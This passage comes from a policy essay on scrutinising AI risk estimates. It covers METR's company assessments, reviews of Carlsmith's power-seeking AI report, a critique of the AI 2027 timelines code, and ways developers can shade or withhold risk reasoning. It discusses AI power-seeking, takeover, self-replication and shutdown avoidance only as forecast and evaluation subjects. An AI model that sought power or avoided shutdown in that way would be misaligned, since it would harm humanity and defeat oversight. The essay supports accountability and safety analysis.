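A company could leave at any point before approving the use of its unpublished information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. We therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the results from those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

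The companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned this in the report only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Under the four tests, by contrast, METR could comment even on redactions that did not affect its view, so readers learned more about what the company had chosen to hide.

METR said it accepted these terms because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. This dependence affected the project's design and which redactions METR challenged. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator might have found them very useful.

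METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026 and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. But as long as participation is voluntary, a company that dislikes the new standards can decline to take part.

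## Criticism by outsiders who have only the published material

Most critics of a risk estimate have only the published material to work from. They can't question a developer's staff or read its internal documents the way METR did. Each further disclosure lets them do something new. The table uses the invented extortion example, in which the expected loss with AI is $38.9m a year and the limit is $50m.

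| What a critic can do | What the analysts must publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check the arithmetic | Every value and the rule that combines them | 30 groups × 12 attempts × 0.09 × $1.2m = $38.9m |
| Substitute other inputs | What each input means, its range, and which inputs should change together | With 40 groups, the loss is $51.8m and the system fails |
| Change the structure | The steps, their dependencies and the reasons for them, plus working code if the model is too complicated to rebuild | With a second way of taking control, the loss is $58.3m |
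| Test one component | A definition precise enough to measure, and an estimate dated before the test | A trial measures how often people with AI enter a network |
| Watch for an assumption to fail | A list of assumptions, with the events that would count against each | Police count 35 active groups |

A critic who changes a number may be using a different definition rather than disagreeing with the analysts. For example, someone who counts 40 criminal groups may be including gangs that the analysts treated as branches of a single group.

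A critic can sometimes do one of the later checks without the earlier ones. If a developer publishes the steps of its risk model but not the values, outsiders can dispute the steps and insert their own numbers, though they can't check the developer's calculation. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where some participants thought that a model's structure may often be more useful to share than its raw values, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere.

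### Twelve reviewers and six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI gives critics six probabilities to work with, and anyone can check that their product, 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, is 0.051, or about 5%. His employer, Open Philanthropy, asked reviewers to answer a set list of questions (Aschenbrenner, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, 2021), so their answers are easy to compare. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) eventually collected twelve reviews. Another reviewer, an academic economist, declined to make theirs public.

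Open Philanthropy later paid for 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to do the same exercise. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Twelve reviewers | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
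| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power than attractive ones that do | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Below 1% to 95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Below 0.1% to 98% | 40% |
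| All six | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The highest total, from Nate Soares, is nearly four million times the lowest, from David Thorstad. Soares merged several premises, so the ranges for every premise after the first exclude him. He praised the report's reasoning in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) but called its 5% estimate much too low.

Readers who had only the totals would know that the reviewers disagreed but not about what. Thorstad and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave almost the same probability that such systems will be possible by 2070 (75% and 77%), and both gave the last premise 98%. The product of Kokotajlo's six answers is about two million times Thorstad's. Of that difference, a factor of 750 comes from the premise about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, and a factor of 190 comes from the premise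 about whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would tend to seek power at all. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult and doubted that the world would respond adequately to early warnings.

People can also reach similar totals while disagreeing about the premises. David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave the systems only a 10% chance of being possible by 2070, but thought a trillion-dollar failure was 95% likely if the earlier premises held. The engineer put the same two probabilities at 90% and 10%. News that such systems were arriving sooner than expected should therefore raise Wallace's estimate far more than the engineer's.

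Some differences between estimates came from the wording of the premises. The reviewer who put the last premise below 0.1% may have misread it, and the next lowest answer was 50%. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged them. He disclosed this and a few other changes to the published data, so readers can undo them.

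### When the parts and the whole disagree

Ben Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiplied to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Both suspected that splitting the argument into many premises had pushed the product down. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. When judging each premise, people may forget to assume that the earlier ones are true, or may avoid probabilities close to 100% out of caution. A commenter on the reviews pointed out that adding ten premises that are certain, but cautiously given 99% each, would lower the result by almost a tenth.

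Carlsmith accepted this concern but replied, in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that a claim that isn't broken into steps can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. He had added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises and framed it both for and against catastrophe. According to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a year after the report he raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

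The superforecasters' medians for the six premises don't multiply to their median for the whole argument either, giving about 0.2% rather than 1%. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, a second gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%, but the median of the forecasters' own totals is 18%. A critic who has only the medians can't tell whether the forecasters were inconsistent, and would need each person's answers to check.

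### Disagreement after both sides have read everything

The superforecasters' reviews did little to change Carlsmith's mind. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), he wrote that he found few of their written arguments persuasive, and that without such arguments he didn't know how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people considering the risk lower than he did. He still moved his estimate somewhat towards theirs, reasoning that he would have raised it if their numbers had been higher than his.

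Carlsmith also suggested that much of a forecaster's skill may lie in deciding how much weight to give each consideration, which is harder to put into an argument. If so, critics could read every argument the forecaster considered and still not know why some were given more weight than others.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a longer exchange would help by having 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, discuss the risk for eight weeks (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the median concerned participant put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

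The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups by only about one point on average. The groups were much closer on whether AI would have severe effects on humanity within a thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

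Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't show how everyone responds to published reasoning. But these participants could question their opponents for weeks as well as read a document, so we shouldn't expect publication alone to produce agreement about the probability of catastrophe. A regulator who waits for critics and developers to agree may wait indefinitely, because differences in worldview are harder to settle than errors in a calculation. The regulator can still get from the exchange a list of the premises on which they differ, and some idea of how much each new piece of evidence would matter.

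### Rerunning the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, worked on it. The group also released the code for its timelines model, which estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The model forecasts a capability rather than a harm, but critics can check it as they would a risk model.

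That June titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the roughly 300 lines of code. titotal is a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's time horizons, here for an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double. In the version to which the forecasters gave about 45% of the probability, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first n doublings take

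45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full simulation's most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10% matters much more. At 5%, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30 months. The forecasters had given this parameter no uncertainty, though Lifland added some in an update that June.

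titotal found another fault by running the model backwards. The forecasters assumed that AI tools speed up AI research, with a multiplier of about 1.1 at the start of the forecast and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Extended back to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down. The cause was a mistake in how the code filled in the values between the two points. It took their geometric mean, so halfway through the forecast the multiplier was

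√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to do this only for the part of the multiplier above 1, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code therefore had AI speeding up research far too early.

The forecasters preferred their more complicated method, which starts from the date when AI systems master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. In the write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores and put that date between early 2026 and early 2027, with 80% confidence. But the code didn't use the curve. It used ranges the forecasters chose themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He told titotal that the curve had "informed" these judgements. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have thought that the test data determined the date.

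The write-up's sensitivity analysis of the curve also left out values that would have changed the result. A system needs a score of 1.5 to count as mastering RE-Bench. The forecasters guessed that scores would level off at 2.0 and reported that limits between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. As titotal pointed out, no system would ever reach 1.5 if the limit were 1.4. The AI 2027 website also showed a graph that didn't come from the model. Lifland compared it with actual simulations and agreed that it wasn't representative.

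### What the forecasters changed

The forecasters had offered to pay people who found mistakes, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Their full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, followed in December 2025. Correcting the research multiplier moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. Together, all the corrections and improvements moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler method, using Lifland's inputs, and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

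The forecasters rejected the nanosecond test. They argued that the difficulty of doubling the time horizon depends on how capable AI systems already are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. With a start of 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would then take about 16 years, and the curve would reach infinity after about 160 years instead of 45 months, ignoring any help from AI tools. The Reddit user had changed only the starting horizon, which the forecasters could have prevented by publishing how they thought the two inputs were connected.

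They also stood by the accelerating curve, and said they should have given it more than 45% probability. They argued that an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually be faster than exponential. They expect planning and correcting mistakes to matter most in long tasks, and think these skills carry over from one long task to another. titotal doubted that a jump from one week to one year is easier than one from one hour to one week, since short tasks have many more tutorials and examples for AI systems to learn from.

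titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points and found that they matched almost equally well, so the existing data couldn't distinguish between them. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

New measurements could test the assumption, but slowly. With the original inputs, and ignoring help from AI tools, five doublings from 15 minutes to eight hours would take 22.5 months if every doubling took the same time and 18.4 months if each took 10% less time than the last. The difference is about four months, or roughly one doubling. The choice of tasks alone can throw METR's estimates off by about that much, so testing even a precise prediction may require years of data.

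The two sides still disagree about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support. The forecasters replied that people have to act on some view of the future, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Running the code can't settle this disagreement, but it did correct a widely read forecast.

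### Who does the checking

The AI 2027 site had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, and the forecasters said hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it. The faulty multiplier was still in the model when titotal examined it. He did the work in his spare time, and his article was almost as long as the write-up it criticized.

Easier checks miss more problems. A blogger had opened the same code and set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because the curve looked suspicious, but later admitted to missing most of the problems that titotal found (*The practical value of flawed models*). Changing an input takes minutes, but to criticize the structure, titotal had to work out equations missing from the write-up and compare them with past data.

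Critics make mistakes too. titotal at first wrote that the write-up had left out the RE-Bench date, then found it in a table and apologized. He had shown Lifland the article before publication and released the code for his graphs. Both decisions let others check his critique as well as the model, and thezvi praised them in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

Published code is often less useful than this. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022), Ana Trisovic and colleagues tried to run more than 9,000 files that researchers had deposited in the Harvard Dataverse archive, all written in the statistical language R. On the first attempt, 74% stopped with an error. After the team automatically fixed common problems, such as references to folders on the original author's computer, 56% still failed. Analysts who want outsiders to rerun a risk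 model should also publish the data, list the software versions they used, and test the whole package on a computer that has never run it. Even then, code that runs without an error may give the wrong answer, as the AI 2027 code did.

Jackson and colleagues report that few experts know both a field such as cybersecurity and enough about AI, and that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up with new risks. A physicist could find faults in the AI 2027 code without being an AI expert, but might not notice an unrealistic step in a modelled cyberattack. Open Philanthropy recruited reviewers for Carlsmith's report, and the AI Futures Project offered bounties for criticism. If titotal spent 100 hours on his critique, which is only a guess, the $500 he received came to $5 an hour. If a developer publishes a long risk report without paying critics or attracting volunteers, it may receive no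 serious criticism, and readers can mistake the lack of criticism for approval.

### Assumption registers

Critics who can't rerun a model can still watch for signs that it has gone out of date, provided they know what to look for. An assumption register is the record of assumptions, evidence and confidence that Jackson and colleagues' workshop participants wanted, with a specific event that would trigger a revision of each assumption. Part of a register for the extortion model might look like this, with invented entries:

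| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence that it holds for a year | Event that triggers revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 groups are active | Police and incident reports | 70% | Police count 35 groups |
| Average damage is about $1.2m | Insurance claims | 60% | Claims average over $1.4m for two quarters |
| Criminals have one way of taking control | Interviews with investigators | 80% | An investigator documents another way |
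| AI raises the chance of entering a network only to 0.6 | A trial with volunteers | 70% | A newer AI system does better in the same trial |

The workshop participants generally agreed that analysts shouldn't update a risk model on a fixed schedule alone. A yearly review may come too late when AI is improving quickly, and may waste effort when nothing has changed. Revisions would still be frequent, because if a register contains twelve independent assumptions and each has a 95% chance of lasting the year, there is a 46% chance that at least one fails in that time.

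If the analysts set each trigger at the parameter's break-even value, such as 39 groups, all four parameters could rise by 7% and take the loss past $50m without reaching any trigger. The analysts should therefore also recalculate the total whenever new figures arrive.

Outsiders can act on a trigger only if they can see that it has occurred. Jackson and colleagues suggest watching incident databases, intelligence about attackers, and records of how customers use AI systems. Those records normally stay inside the company, so a register should list which triggers the public can observe and who is responsible for checking the rest.

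The AI 2027 forecasters said that future updates from METR could change their view of the recent speed-up in time horizons. That is almost a register entry, but it doesn't specify how slow the next few doublings would need to be for them to give the accelerating curve less weight.

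## How the reasoning can be slanted or withheld

The AI 2027 forecasters published their code and paid people to find mistakes in it. A developer with a system to sell has less reason to welcome criticism, and it can choose convenient inputs or withhold important material. Even a complete and honest risk report may change nothing if nobody reads it or can demand an answer from the developer.

### Shading the inputs

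In the invented extortion example, a developer could lower each of the four parameters by 20%.

| Parameter | Best guess | Plausible range | Shaded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 30 | 20 to 60 | 24 |
| Attempts per group per year | 12 | 8 to 15 | 9.6 |
| Probability of success | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0.072 |
| Damage per success | $1.2m | $0.8m to $3m | $0.96m |
| Expected yearly loss | $38.9m | | $15.9m |

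Every shaded value lies within its range, so a critic who checks them one at a time will find nothing implausible. But the model multiplies the four values, and lowering each by 20% cuts the expected loss by 59%, since 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The uplift over the $10m baseline falls from $28.9m to $5.9m, so the system would easily pass if a regulator allowed an uplift of at most $20m. Lowering each parameter by only 6.3% would have been enough to pass. In a model that multiplies ten parameters, shading each by 20% would cut the result by 89%.

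Analysts can slant an estimate without meaning to. Those who hope a system will pass may look harder for flaws in high figures than in low ones. People who want a high estimate can slant it upward. For example, raising each of the four parameters by 20% gives a loss of $80.6m.

A critic who has independent estimates of all the parameters can check whether the developer's values all lean the same way. If the developer's errors are honest and unrelated, each value is about as likely to be above the outside estimate as below it. All the values would then be below in only one case in 16 for a model with four parameters, and one in 1,024 for a model with ten. But honest analysts can also lean one way for a shared reason, such as a belief that criminals are slow to adopt new tools, so the pattern is a reason to ask questions but not proof of bad faith.

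Risk thresholds give a company more reason to slant its risk estimates, because the estimates then determine whether it can release its product. Koessler and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these estimates lets a company reach the answer it wants with "an added veneer of plausibility". The temptation is weaker, but still present, when the company uses risk estimates only to set its capability thresholds.

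Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify companies' estimates, which might mean making their own. They also suggest requiring companies to involve more outside assessors with more varied backgrounds, or to give each step of a scenario to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much AI helps with planning, another how much it helps with acquiring the pathogen, and others would cover growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. None of them would know the total, so none would know how far to lower an estimate to bring the total under the threshold. They could still share a bias, though. If the model multiplies five estimates that are each 20% too low, the result is 67% too low.

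An international body that compares independently built models might be harder to sway than a single company's assessors. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But governments that prefer low estimates have pressured that panel, and its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate is changing. AI developers and their governments would have similar reasons to press for low figures.

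### Fixing the method before the results

A developer can also slant an estimate through its choice of method. The four versions of the extortion model gave losses from $30.2m to $58.3m, and two of them were within a $50m limit. A developer that saw all four results before choosing could publish the $30.2m version and describe every step accurately. It could also wait to see the results before choosing a rule for combining experts' answers, a choice that changed one result 22-fold.

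The developer can rule this out by registering its method before it has any results. It would give a regulator or a public archive a dated copy of the scenarios, the structure of the model, the exact questions for the experts and the rule for combining their answers. The copy would also state the threshold and whether it applies to the average loss or to the loss calculated from the best guesses. The developer could still change the method, but readers would see the change and could ask why. If Anthropic had registered a plan for its survey of 16 employees, readers could have checked whether it had always intended to follow up with only the five who gave high answers.

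Medical researchers already register their trials, which requires them to name a primary outcome, the one by which they will judge the treatment. A trial usually measures several outcomes, and researchers who choose the main one afterwards can present one that looked good by luck. If a drug does nothing, and each of ten independent outcomes has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit anyway, there is a 22% chance that at least one will.

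Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease and related conditions, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The other 25 were published in 2000 or later and were all registered before publication, and only two of them (8%) found a significant benefit.

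Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether success was harder to show in the later trials because more of them compared new treatments with existing ones. Placebo use was similar in both groups, at 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones.

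Kaplan and Irvin say their comparison can't show that registration caused the fall, because they had few trials and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for new treatments to help, and the institute became more involved in designing and running the trials. The trials also measured different outcomes. About half of the earlier ones judged a treatment by measures such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, while most of the later ones counted heart attacks, deaths and similar events, which are usually harder to prevent.

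Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if researchers had registered it at any time before publication. Twelve of the 25 trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so researchers could not have registered them at the outset. Some may therefore have named their primary outcome when the trial was well under way.

AI developers could register late in the same way. A company may test a system for months before it writes a risk report, and by then it knows roughly which methods will give a low estimate. To prevent this, the company would need to register its method before those tests begin, or a regulator would need to write the method.

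Registration also works best when the method can stay the same. Jackson and colleagues expect that thresholds registered in advance will need simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory research does. But a developer shouldn't ignore a danger it discovers later because the registered method left it out. It can publish the registered and revised results together. Registering a bad model doesn't improve it. A developer that skews the ranges or leaves out a scenario before registering can follow its plan exactly and still get an estimate that is too low.

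### Keeping parts of the reasoning back

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some material. A detailed risk model of an attack could show criminals which step is hardest and where AI would help them most. Training details could help competitors. A company that describes a danger before it has a safeguard may give evidence to someone who later sues it. But a company can also use any of these reasons to hide a weak argument. State laws that allow redactions, and METR's tests of those redactions, only partly limit this.

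The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop proposed several ways to share such material. Each one leaves the public unable to check something.

| Proposal | Intended benefit | What the public can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the model's structure widely but give sensitive parameters and detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies | Outsiders can dispute the steps without receiving a guide to an attack | The arithmetic, and whether the developer shaded the inputs |
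| Give different audiences different risk models, according to their security clearance or legal powers | Each government agency receives the details it needs | Whether the versions agree, and which scenarios the public version leaves out |
| Create safe harbours, which protect people who disclose a danger in good faith from legal consequences | Developers can report a danger before they have a remedy | Whether the disclosure was complete, since there may be no lawsuit to bring out the rest |

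With the first two, the public has to rely on the trusted body. Jackson and colleagues add that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it. Some participants wanted a body independent of government and industry, and cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators. Such a body would decide what the public learns, so it should at least announce which estimates it has checked and whether it found them sound.

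### When disclosure changes behaviour

Governments have required companies to disclose information on subjects such as food, pollution and finance, and the effects have been studied extensively. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed 18 such policies and concluded that they are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

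Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) argue in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that a transparency policy works only if people notice the information and act on it, and the organisation that disclosed it notices their reaction and improves. This happens mainly when the information fits into decisions that both sides already make.

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades met these conditions. From 1997, restaurants had to display an A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Customers saw the grade when deciding where to eat. Restaurants with high grades earned more, those with a C earned less, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Inspectors began to distort the grades once they mattered to the restaurants, so the grades were not perfectly reliable.

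Disclosure of medical errors did much less. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year and recommended that hospitals disclose serious ones. Several states required this, but errors are hard to tell from unavoidable complications and often go unnoticed. Most patients also ignored the hospital reports that existed. They followed the advice of doctors and relatives instead, and many couldn't choose their hospital.

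AI risk reports are more like the hospital reports than the restaurant grades. Anthropic's August report takes more than six hours to read at two minutes a page. The developer also assigns its own grade, whereas an inspector graded the restaurants. Diners can avoid a dirty restaurant, but an AI-assisted cyberattack can harm people who have never used the system, and they can't escape the risk by switching to another. A risk report is therefore more likely to have an effect through regulators, insurers, investors and large customers, if they read it before making a decision that matters to the developer.

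Shorter documents help ordinary readers. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) cites an experiment with letters about a US tax credit that many eligible people don't claim. The original letter led 14% of recipients to claim it. A simpler letter raised the figure by six percentage points, and a more complicated one lowered it by four. But simplifying a risk estimate, at the extreme to a verbal grade such as "low", can remove what a critic needs. A developer can publish a short summary along with the full reasoning and rely on specialists to interpret the reasoning. A US rule that makes employers tell workers about hazardous chemicals seems to have had more effect in workplaces with a union that could interpret the information.

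Disclosure sometimes changes how the discloser behaves, even when readers hardly react. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. Most studies of calorie labels found little or no effect on what customers ordered, but fast-food chains in areas that required the labels added healthier main dishes. Average calories didn't improve, apparently because the most fattening dishes became more fattening. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, note that some chemical companies reduced their pollution before the public had responded to the disclosed figures.

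Anthropic's pilot report seems to have had a similar effect, since writing it led the company to revise its account of the threats before publication. That benefit may not last. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that companies respond because they overestimate public attention, and may stop once they learn otherwise. A developer whose long risk reports attract little notice could likewise start to treat them as a formality.

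Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make behaviour worse. In one series of experiments, some advisers earned more if the people they advised guessed too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they did better and the people they advised did worse. Other participants judged it less unethical to exaggerate if the person receiving the advice knew about the conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues call this moral licensing. These were simple experiments with individuals, whereas many people work on a company's report. Still, readers shouldn't assume that disclosing a commercial interest makes a developer's estimate less biased.

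Companies may also improve the figures they disclose without reducing the harm. US factories that had to report their toxic releases cut them overall, but Fung and colleagues note that some only changed how they estimated the releases, and others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic. An AI developer could similarly lower its risk estimates by choosing favorable inputs, or reduce the risk in the scenarios it publishes while the risk in others grows.

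Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for alternatives to disclosure when there is no agreed way to measure a risk, when nobody can explain it clearly, or when the responsible agency can't oversee the disclosures. Rules or bans may then work better. The risk of an AI catastrophe arguably already meets the first two conditions. But a regulator that writes rules for developers still needs to know how the harm might happen and what each safeguard is supposed to prevent, so it can use the published reasoning even if the public doesn't read it.

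### Requiring a reply

A critic who finds a serious mistake may get no answer. The AI 2027 forecasters replied to titotal and corrected their model, but they were free to ignore him. Anthropic accepted Claude's criticisms of its August report but published the report without fully addressing them.

A regulator could require the developer to answer in writing, by a deadline, any supported criticism that would change the decision if it were right. The developer would have to recalculate the estimate or explain why the critic was wrong. Break-even values would keep the number of replies manageable by showing which criticisms could change the decision. Under the $50m limit, the developer could ignore a critic who counts 31 criminal groups instead of 30, but would have to answer one who counts 39. It would also have to answer several small objections if together they raised the loss above the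 limit. Someone would still need to judge the replies, because a developer could meet the deadline with a poor answer.

### A record to compare with events

Even slanted reasoning, once published, can be compared with what happens later. The extortion model predicts about 17 successful attacks in a year with the shaded inputs and about 32 with the original ones. If 32 attacks succeed and they are independent of one another, the shaded model gave only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of that many. A developer that had published only the word "low" would have made no testable prediction.

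People can check only the individual parts of a catastrophe estimate against events. If the developer assumed 24 criminal groups and police count 35, the developer can call this an honest mistake. That explanation is harder to believe if its other assumptions were also too low, or if its files contained better evidence when it published. The written reasons are especially useful here because they show what the developer claimed to know at the time.

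A developer that withholds a file can still publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. If the file becomes public years later, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is unaltered. They can't tell from the hash whether the file was complete.

The comparison comes after the system's release, so it can't protect the first victims. It also gives a developer that fears lawsuits a reason to write vaguely. Regulators would therefore need to require definite values and dates, and to penalise omitting them at least as heavily as an honest estimate that proves wrong.
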